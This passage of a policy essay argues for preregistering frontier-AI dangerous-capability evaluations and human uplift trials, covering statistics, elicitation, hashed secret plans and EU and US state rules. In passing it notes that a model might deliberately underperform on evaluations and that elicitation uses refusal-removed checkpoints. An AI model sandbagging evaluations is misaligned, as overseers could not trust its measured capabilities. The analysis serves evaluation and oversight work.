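
Under Vaccaro's template, pilots come before registration, and researchers state how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. They can also register conditional steps, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. Piloting first is more realistic for a lab, because its staff will have tried many prompts before anyone writes a plan. A dishonest researcher could still register only the version that worked and lie about the rest.

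The most detailed proposal for uplift studies is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which has 33 items. Researchers following it would register a single primary outcome, the smallest effect that matters in practice, and numerical limits for pausing or stopping the trial. If they later changed the primary outcome, they would report both the original and the new one.

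The guidelines' significance threshold could backfire in a safety test. For new claims about AI's effects, they set it at 0.005 instead of 0.05 to prevent false positives in a young field. With 26 people per arm, that would cut the chance of detecting an uplift of 0.8 standard deviations from 80% to roughly 50%. The guidelines also suggest planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which at the stricter threshold would take about 220 people per arm, nearly three times as many as Active Site had. If a lab is instead testing whether uplift is below a limit, the stricter threshold makes it harder to declare a model harmless. A plan should specify which claim has to meet the stricter threshold.

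Preregistering a test also doesn't make it relevant. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. One is that a model that fails a stand-in task would also fail the dangerous task it represents. If an attacker could cause the same harm another way, even a preregistered test would give false reassurance. Writing the assumption into the plan at least lets experts dispute it before the developer has a result to defend.

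### Registering a test for a model that doesn't exist yet

Anyone can query a released model in secret and then register the prompt that worked, whereas a psychologist can't analyse data before collecting it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers work out a procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can't tune the prompt to that model because it isn't out when they register.

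Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which almost none could have been. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The second day was actually lower about half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and counted a combination as misleading if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

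On the next model released, 17 of 23 misleading combinations (74%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) for the diaries were no longer misleading. The team also followed its own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of seven combinations that had been misleading on the previous model, six no longer were on Grok 4.20.

Luck explains much of the diary result. There were only 100 pairs of diaries, so a model guessing at random would reach 53% nearly a third of the time. By a count from the paper's results, about a quarter of all the diary combinations crossed the line, so about three quarters of the misleading ones would have failed on the next model by chance alone. A fresh set of diaries might have exposed them just as well. Some tricks did carry over in the reviews, where about 88% of all combinations on later models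 stayed under the line but only 74% of the previously misleading ones did. The registered test is too small to add much, because six out of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

The idea still suits AI labs, which know months ahead that they will have a new model to test. The wait is also short for outside researchers, since the median would have been about ten days for someone who registered on a random day during the study.

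If misleading prompts often fail on the next model, good prompts may too. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a lab that used only the prompt it had tuned on its previous model might miss what the new model can do, and the lab would benefit from the low score. Thomas and colleagues found no detectable loss of power when they built real effects into the diary data, but comparing two diaries needs far less elicitation than planning a long laboratory procedure. A lab should always run the registered prompt, but it should also try others.

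### A one-page plan for an uplift trial

In this invented registration, a lab wants to measure how much a new model helps biology graduates plan a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Participants | 160 biology graduates with no research experience, randomly assigned to the internet plus the model or to the internet with AI tools blocked |
| Primary outcome | Average score out of 100 from two experts who don't know which group wrote each plan |
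| Largest tolerable effect | 10 points, because a panel of biosecurity experts judged that a larger gain would remove a major obstacle |
| Sample size | 70 people per group after dropouts, giving a harmless model a 90% chance of passing if scores have a standard deviation of 20 |
| Elicitation floor | Final checkpoint with refusals removed, web search and code tools, at least 200 staff hours of prompt development, two hours' training for participants |
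| Analysis | 90% confidence interval for the difference, calculated once for everyone as assigned and once for those who used their assigned tools |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 160 participants or 12 weeks; nobody compares the groups before then |
| Quality check | The internet-only group must average between 15 and 75 |
| If both intervals are entirely below 10 | Release with current safeguards |
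| If either interval includes 10, or the quality check fails | Add stronger safeguards until a new trial with new people settles the question |
| If either interval is entirely above 10 | Delay release until outside testers have tried to break the stronger safeguards |

With 70 people per group, the interval extends about 5.6 points either side of the estimate. If the model raised scores by 3 points, the interval would be −2.6 to 8.6, and the lab could release the model. If the increase were 6 points, the interval would be 0.4 to 11.6, and the lab would have to add safeguards. An ordinary significance test on the 6-point result would give a p-value of about 0.08, so without the plan, the lab could have reported "no significant uplift" and released the model.

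Under this rule, a model with a true uplift of 5 points, half the limit, would pass only about 43% of the time. To raise that to 90%, the lab would need about 275 people per group. The lab can decide before the trial whether to pay for more people or risk an unclear result.

The plan requires two analyses because people don't always use the tools they are given. The guidelines for randomised trials recommend analysing everyone in their assigned group, which is cautious when researchers hope to show a benefit but lenient in a safety trial. If the model adds 12 points for people who use it but a fifth of the group never open it, the average gain is 9.6 points, just under the limit. Excluding those people could bias the result, since they may differ from the rest, so the model has to pass both analyses.

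The stopping rule prevents a lab that checks the results every week from stopping as soon as the interval happens to fall below 10. The quality check detects a task so easy that the internet-only group does well enough to leave little room for the model to help, as in Anthropic's eight-person pilot, or so hard that almost everyone fails.

### Is elicitation too exploratory to register?

Staff who elicit a model's abilities want to find the most it can do. They test prompts and tools, read the transcripts, correct what went wrong and try again. A plan that fixed the method on the first day would prevent these improvements. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which techniques such as tool use and step-by-step reasoning each raised benchmark scores enough to rival much larger models, so fixing the method too early could badly understate a danger.

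A plan can instead fix a minimum amount of testing. The lab commits to using certain tools and at least a set amount of computing and number of hours, logs every run, and reports the highest score. Staff can do more than the plan requires. Allowing this is fairly safe on a dangerous-capability test, because extra testing can only raise the highest score, which the lab would rather not do. On a coding benchmark that the lab will use in advertising, the lab wants a high score, so the plan also needs to set a maximum.

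*Aegix Pulse* (2026), a paper about a system for generating personalised content, is a small example. It fixed the test data, grader, scoring and stopping rules before the formal test. It also capped the number of changes to the system and kept every failed attempt. Results from a later version tuned on the formal test data could not be presented as fresh evidence. A lab could follow the same rule by developing its prompts on some of the questions and scoring the best one on the rest. The top score would then not be inflated by luck in choosing the prompt.

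Requiring a minimum number of hours of elicitation is a poor way to ensure effort, since 200 hours of half-hearted prompting would satisfy the plan. A requirement based on results would be better. The lab could give an outside team 40 hours with the model and treat its own elicitation as adequate only if the team scored no more than, say, five points higher than the lab did.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify a claim of adequate elicitation when the threat is a human attacker, because evaluators can give themselves more access than any attacker would have, including fine-tuning and a version of the model without safety training. They see no comparable argument when the worry is what a model might do by itself. Evaluators would then have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and the model might underperform on purpose.

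### Can a plan keep up with new models?

Speed is a more serious practical problem. According to METR (2026), a rigorous trial can take many weeks, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out during the biology trial METR described.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in fields including biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and labour. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* summarises the interviews as showing that practitioners repeatedly found AI did not fit the usual assumptions of a trial. The models changed, the comparison group's ordinary tools improved, participants differed in how well they could use AI, and it was hard to keep people from using AI outside a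 controlled setting. The solutions in the team's RAND report, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, include shared libraries of standard tasks and evaluation tools with numbered versions, so that later researchers know what an earlier trial used.

Registration adds very little to the delay, nearly all of which comes from the trial itself. A lab can write a standing protocol once and apply it to every new model. The lab would specify which models qualify, precisely enough for an outsider to check, and add dated amendments when something had to change. Each amendment should state which results the staff had already seen. If a lab replaced a flawed test, it could run both versions on one model so that readers could tell how much of a change in the score came from the test.

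A protocol can't make an eight-week trial fit into a two-week gap, but a lab could run trials at intervals, use benchmarks in between, and register in advance what will trigger a new trial. For example, it could commit to starting one when a model scores ten points higher than the last model it tested in a trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar approach, in which a few large trials identify exactly where AI helps and those moments are turned into a benchmark that evaluators can run on every new model. However, a benchmark built around one generation of models may miss the ways a later one helps.

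METR advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgently needed, and to think in advance about which results would trigger them. A lab with its safeguards ready would also find it easier to keep to its registered decision, since it would lose less by following the plan.

Frequent amendments could make a standing protocol meaningless. Anthropic gave up its predefined tests partly because its best tests changed too often, and a lab with that problem might amend its protocol before every release. But readers could count the amendments and see how many came after a worrying result.

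### Plans that would be dangerous to publish

A full plan for a weapons-related trial might include the same hazardous details that labs keep out of their model reports, such as the questions, the grading scheme and methods for bypassing the model's refusals. The simplest solution is to split the plan into public and private parts. In the invented example, the lab could publish the whole table and withhold the task instructions and the grading scheme.

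The lab could then deposit the secret part with a trusted outside body, which would check it against the final report. Or it could publish a cryptographic hash of the secret part, which is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing even a comma in the file produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. When the lab later shares the file with the public or an auditor, they can recalculate the code and confirm that nothing has changed.

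If outsiders can guess everything in a hashed file except one number, such as a threshold, they can find it by hashing the file with each likely value until one matches. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this. A lab could also post hashes of 20 different plans and later reveal only the one that fitted its results. Ordinary registries have some protection against this. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF eventually makes plans public. Neither protection works on hashes, because the hashes of two almost identical files look unrelated, and a public hash doesn't reveal the plan behind it. So the lab would have to give each trial a public number and allow only one hash per trial, with any replacement dated and explained.

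A hash also can't show that a secret plan was good. A plan that sets the tolerable effect far too high, at 50 points, will still match its hash. Anything that affects the decision is better deposited with experts who can read it. A hash is most useful for material that only has to stay the same, such as a set of test questions.

### When description is better than a test

After a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that people vary too much, and success is too hard to measure, for hypothesis tests of uplift to make sense. In the pilot, ten employees without laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. The team recommends recording in detail what people do at each step and treating those observations as a main result. It also argues that uplift studies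 don't currently have to produce a single go or no-go answer.

This is good advice for a pilot. An early version of the study used a model that could see and speak, and it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. No significance test would have found that error. It suggests that having models refuse to give detailed instructions for laboratory equipment is a possible safeguard. Researchers also learn from detailed observation which outcome a later trial should measure.

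The argument fails when a company uses a trial to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, because someone has to say beforehand which results would require them. The team's rule for sample size shows why it is hard to do without statistics. Under that rule, if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the group using the model should have about 100 people, so that the trial can detect uplift that succeeds about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including even one such success, and a 95% chance would take about 300 people.

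Their own results also depend on what counts as success.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

With the model, the success rate was three times as high on the first measure and a third higher on the second. With ten people, all three differences could easily be chance, and Romero-Severson and colleagues don't claim otherwise. But a hurried reader could quote any of them. The team could have named the main measure in advance in one sentence and still recorded everything else.

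## Who could make a lab register its evaluations and publish the results?

A journal can hold authors to a plan because they want a publication that only the journal can give them. An AI lab can publish on its own website, so anyone enforcing a plan would have to control something else the lab wants and see enough of its testing to notice a missing result. The FDA is in that position with drug companies. For AI labs, the European Union's AI Office comes closest, but its rules don't require a plan before each test.

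### Journals and conferences

Machine-learning researchers have tried a form of registered report at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. At workshops there in 2020 and 2021, reviewers assessed proposals before the authors ran their experiments. *Reproducibility* describes such initiatives as small, with few submissions compared with the main conferences. Software engineers have adopted registered reports more widely. Their conference on mining software repositories opened a registered reports track in 2020, and other venues in the field followed.

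*Reproducibility* argues that AI venues should make preregistration compulsory, but acknowledges that venues and reviewers would have to agree. Medical editors made it compulsory in 2005 by acting together. AI conferences would find this harder because somebody would have to read the plans as well as the papers, and researchers published about 819,000 papers in information and computer science in 2024, 72% more than in 2019.

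Even a rule adopted by every conference would have little effect on model reports, because labs can publish them without a conference's acceptance. The nine-week wait for a journal's decision on a plan is also longer than most labs take to release a model after training it. Journals would probably have more influence over uplift trials run by universities and non-profits, whose staff want publications and whose trials already take months. A lab that wanted people to believe a result could pay for such a trial and leave the decision to publish with the researchers and the journal.

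### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can refuse to endorse a lab's claims. A contract signed before testing could come close to in-principle acceptance if the evaluator registered its tests and promised to publish whatever it found, and the lab gave up any right to block publication. No such contract appears to be public, so it is hard to know how often evaluators get these terms.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, gives outside evaluators some publication rights. After releasing a model, signatories have to give some independent evaluators free access to it. They can't block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

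Evaluators who test a model before release have weaker protection. The lab must give the AI Office any available reports from them, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The Code sets no limit on how long the lab can delay publication. Judging from the wording, a lab could probably keep a veto by writing a strict confidentiality clause into the contract, though no such case has been reported.

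Evaluators also need enough time to run the tests they register. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting, while the most intensive testing, which can include uplift studies, takes several weeks. An evaluator with less than a week therefore couldn't run an uplift trial it had registered. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

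Evaluators' access depends on the lab. Charnock and colleagues report that labs often let evaluators only question the model and read its answers, and tell them little about how it was built or tested. They propose giving evaluators more access, including to some of the model's internal workings, when a model is much more capable than its predecessors. They also list the lab's own evaluation results among the information it could share. An evaluator with those results could check whether the model report left any out, but would still have to trust the lab to hand over all of them.

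Government institutes don't depend on a lab's fees, and the AI Security Institute eventually wants to define in advance which results would put a model over a capability threshold. But it described its pre-release testing as work done with companies, and thought the science was too young for evaluators to certify a model as safe. An institute that relies on a lab's cooperation may hesitate to publish embarrassing results just before it needs access to the next model. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic over automated research shows that evaluators can publish criticism, at least of a lab that tolerates it.

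An institute could make missing results easier to spot by publishing one protocol and applying it to every leading model. Readers would then see a blank beside the name of any lab that refused to take part or blocked publication. This would probably work better than registering each contract separately, because nobody would need inside information to notice that a result was missing.

### Funders and industry bodies

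Grant conditions would mainly affect non-profits and universities, because the leading labs don't need grants to test their own models. For example, a funder could withhold the last payment until the researchers had published both the plan and the results. No funder of an uplift trial appears to have announced such a condition. It would have required Active Site to publish the plan and results of its trial, both of which could otherwise have stayed private.

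The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, helped fund that trial and knows more than most outsiders about how its members test. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that developers set capability thresholds in advance but then choose how to test each model. They might compare its benchmark scores with an older model's, test whether it removes one obstacle, or have novices work through a simulation of much of an attack. With the same freedom, a drug company could name the target disease in advance and choose the outcome measure later.

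The Forum could make registration a condition of membership. Its members would be writing their own rule, so they would probably agree on a weak one. But even a weak rule with a common start date would mean no member had to go first.

### What the EU requires

Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

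Signatories write a framework that divides each major risk into measurable tiers and explains how they will use the tiers to decide whether a model is acceptable, but they don't have to file a plan for each test. They have to send the AI Office the full framework within five business days of approving it internally. They can change the tiers after seeing a model's results if they send the office the new version and record how and why they changed it. Those rules would have exposed a lab that rewrote a threshold, but they would not have exposed changes to the test itself.

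The reporting rules are much stronger. By the time a model goes on sale, the developer has to give the AI Office "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", along with the methods of elicitation and scoring. The office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it receives an interim report. It can demand an unredacted report, even one that contains trade secrets, unless national security law forbids it.

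The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Even five can be informative. If a model's safeguards made it refuse 30% of the questions in a dangerous-capability test, five random samples would have an 83% chance of including at least one refusal. If it refused 10%, the chance would be 41%.

The AI Office should receive nearly all the results that outsiders lack. But the developer decides which results are relevant, and the duty to report begins only when a model is about to go on sale. A lab that cancelled a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, would apparently not have to file a report on it. The office could argue that a failed version's results were relevant to its successor, but the Code doesn't settle this.

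The public gets far less information. Signatories publish summaries with high-level descriptions of the results, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, access models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is too early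 to tell whether its staff will compare results with earlier plans, as FDA statisticians do.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that labs don't have to disclose some of their most important choices, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. She slightly overstates the gap, because signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must record the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. But the public can't see those records, and the Code doesn't require labs to make the decisions before they see the results. The taxonomy would reveal much more if labs filled it in before testing.

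The Code will probably make it riskier to hide a bad result from the regulator, without much changing what everyone else can read.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies most of its duties to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. They don't have to publish a test plan or list every test.

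New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties from 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | EU Code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan before each test | No, only risk tiers | No, only a framework with thresholds | No, only a framework with thresholds |
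| List of all tests | No, but all relevant results | No | No |
| Report at release | Full report | Summary | Summary |
| Who receives it | AI Office; the public gets a summary | The public | The public |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than an hour, and a fine of 3% of its revenue would be $300 million. Legislators in both states had considered much higher penalties. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 records a cut from an earlier maximum of $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports cuts from $10 million and $30 million.

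Both states' laws cover some models that never go on sale. Large developers normally have to send summaries to the state every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential, so they could alert officials to a worrying unreleased model but wouldn't correct the public record.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets a new office in the state's financial regulator consider extra reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. This power could matter more than the state's fines, because the office could probably use it to require labs to register their main evaluations without a new law. The large developers pay for the office's work, so it could also afford staff to check the plans. But the federal government might challenge a demanding rule.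 In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Making a lab's own promise binding

Both states can also penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework. A lab could therefore replace the journal's promise with a commitment in its framework to register certain evaluations before running them and publish the results by a fixed date, whatever they are. If it then withheld a result, the state's attorney general could sue.

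California's whistleblower protections would make the promise easier to enforce, because the staff who assess a lab's risks can see which tests it has run, while outsiders can't. The law protects these employees when they report the company to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the rules. Withholding an unwelcome result isn't always a violation today, but it would be if the lab had promised to publish it.

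No lab appears to have promised in its framework to register its evaluations and publish the results. A lab that did could drop the promise soon after seeing a bad result, because it can change its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. To prevent that, the lab could write into its framework that any change applies only to evaluations that haven't started.

The same rule may also push labs towards vaguer frameworks unless regulators set a minimum level of detail. Labs risk penalties if they break their commitments, and a commitment to run "appropriate evaluations" is much harder to break than a commitment to run a specific test.

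### A public registry

In *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*, Hill proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov", where organisations would register and assess the psychological, ethical and societal effects of new AI products and major updates before release. High-risk systems would have to meet predefined safety and trust thresholds. The one-page proposal doesn't cover dangerous-capability tests, but the idea could apply to them.

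Such a registry would need a rule for what to register, because an entry for every benchmark run would make the important ones hard to find. A workable registry would probably cover all human uplift trials, which are few and expensive, and any other test a lab plans to use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The deadline for posting results should run from the end of the test, not from the model's release. Otherwise labs could withhold results for models they abandon, as drug companies could for abandoned drugs before 2017.

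A few people could check the entries. The COMPare team needed at most seven hours to check a clinical trial against its plan. If AI evaluations took as long, one person could check 100 of them in 700 hours, or less than half a working year. That person would also need the authority to demand missing results, which would be harder to arrange. Many sponsors on ClinicalTrials.gov miss deadlines for reporting results when nobody fines them.

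### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments, and the US federal government in particular, require the largest developers to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk and publish a summary of the results. Developers would also have to publish a system card for each release that was materially more capable or had materially weaker safeguards, and a report on their overall risks at least every six months. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue.

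Anthropic relies on a standard for the finished report and doesn't propose a plan before testing or a list of all tests. Under that standard, the report should let readers reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to the one they would reach with all of the developer's information. A lab that published only its reassuring results would fail the standard, but readers couldn't tell because they wouldn't know what was missing.

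The proposal deals with this mainly through outside evaluators, who would see the unredacted reports, test the developer's most capable models, question the company and publish a review. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish almost anything, including complaints about how the company had treated them. Anthropic worries that companies would choose the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

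These freedoms would remove much of a lab's control over publication, whereas the state laws leave that control largely intact. An evaluator could ask which other tests the company had run and report a refusal to answer. A registered list would let the evaluator look up the missing tests instead of guessing what to ask. The six-monthly reports would cover substantially riskier models that a company uses internally, but apparently not a failed model that it has stopped using.

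Anthropic already publishes system cards and risk reports, so the proposal would burden it less than it would burden a rival that publishes little. That is a reason to look closely at what the proposal leaves out, but it doesn't make the rest of the proposal less useful.

### Would a lab register voluntarily?

An honest lab has a good reason to register its evaluations, because readers have to discount its good results if they can't distinguish it from a lab that hides bad ones. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test wrongly clears 10% of dangerous models and correctly clears 95% of harmless ones. If the lab registered a single run and the test cleared the model, the reader should lower the chance of danger to about 2.6%. If the reader instead assumes that the lab ran the test three times and published only the best result, the chance should be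 about 6.3%, provided the runs were independent.

Registration also takes little work compared with running an uplift trial. *Reproducibility* cites research in which scientists said preregistration could make projects longer and more stressful, but generally recommended it.

The first lab to register its evaluations might still lose by doing so. Its registry entries would show every failed test and change of plan, while a rival that didn't register would have no such record. Most preregistered psychology studies depart from their plans, so even a careful lab would build up a long public list of deviations, which critics might mistake for evidence of bad practice. Registering would give the lab an advantage in credibility only if readers saw a rival's failure to register as a warning sign.

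Company lawyers would also object, because California and New York prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a registered plan would make it easier to show that a model report had left something out. Both laws exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith, which should protect a lab that disclosed and explained its changes to the plan, but a lawyer might still advise against creating the record at all. Legislators could reduce this concern by stating that a promptly disclosed deviation from the plan is not in itself a violation.

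Labs could also register plans so vague that almost any analysis would fit them, as many economists have done. If one lab did this, its competitors could do the same and claim the same credit for registering. A voluntary scheme would therefore need someone outside the labs to reject inadequate plans before testing began, as the administrators of the parapsychology registry do. The labs would have to agree to give the reviewer that power before any of them knew whose results would turn out badly.
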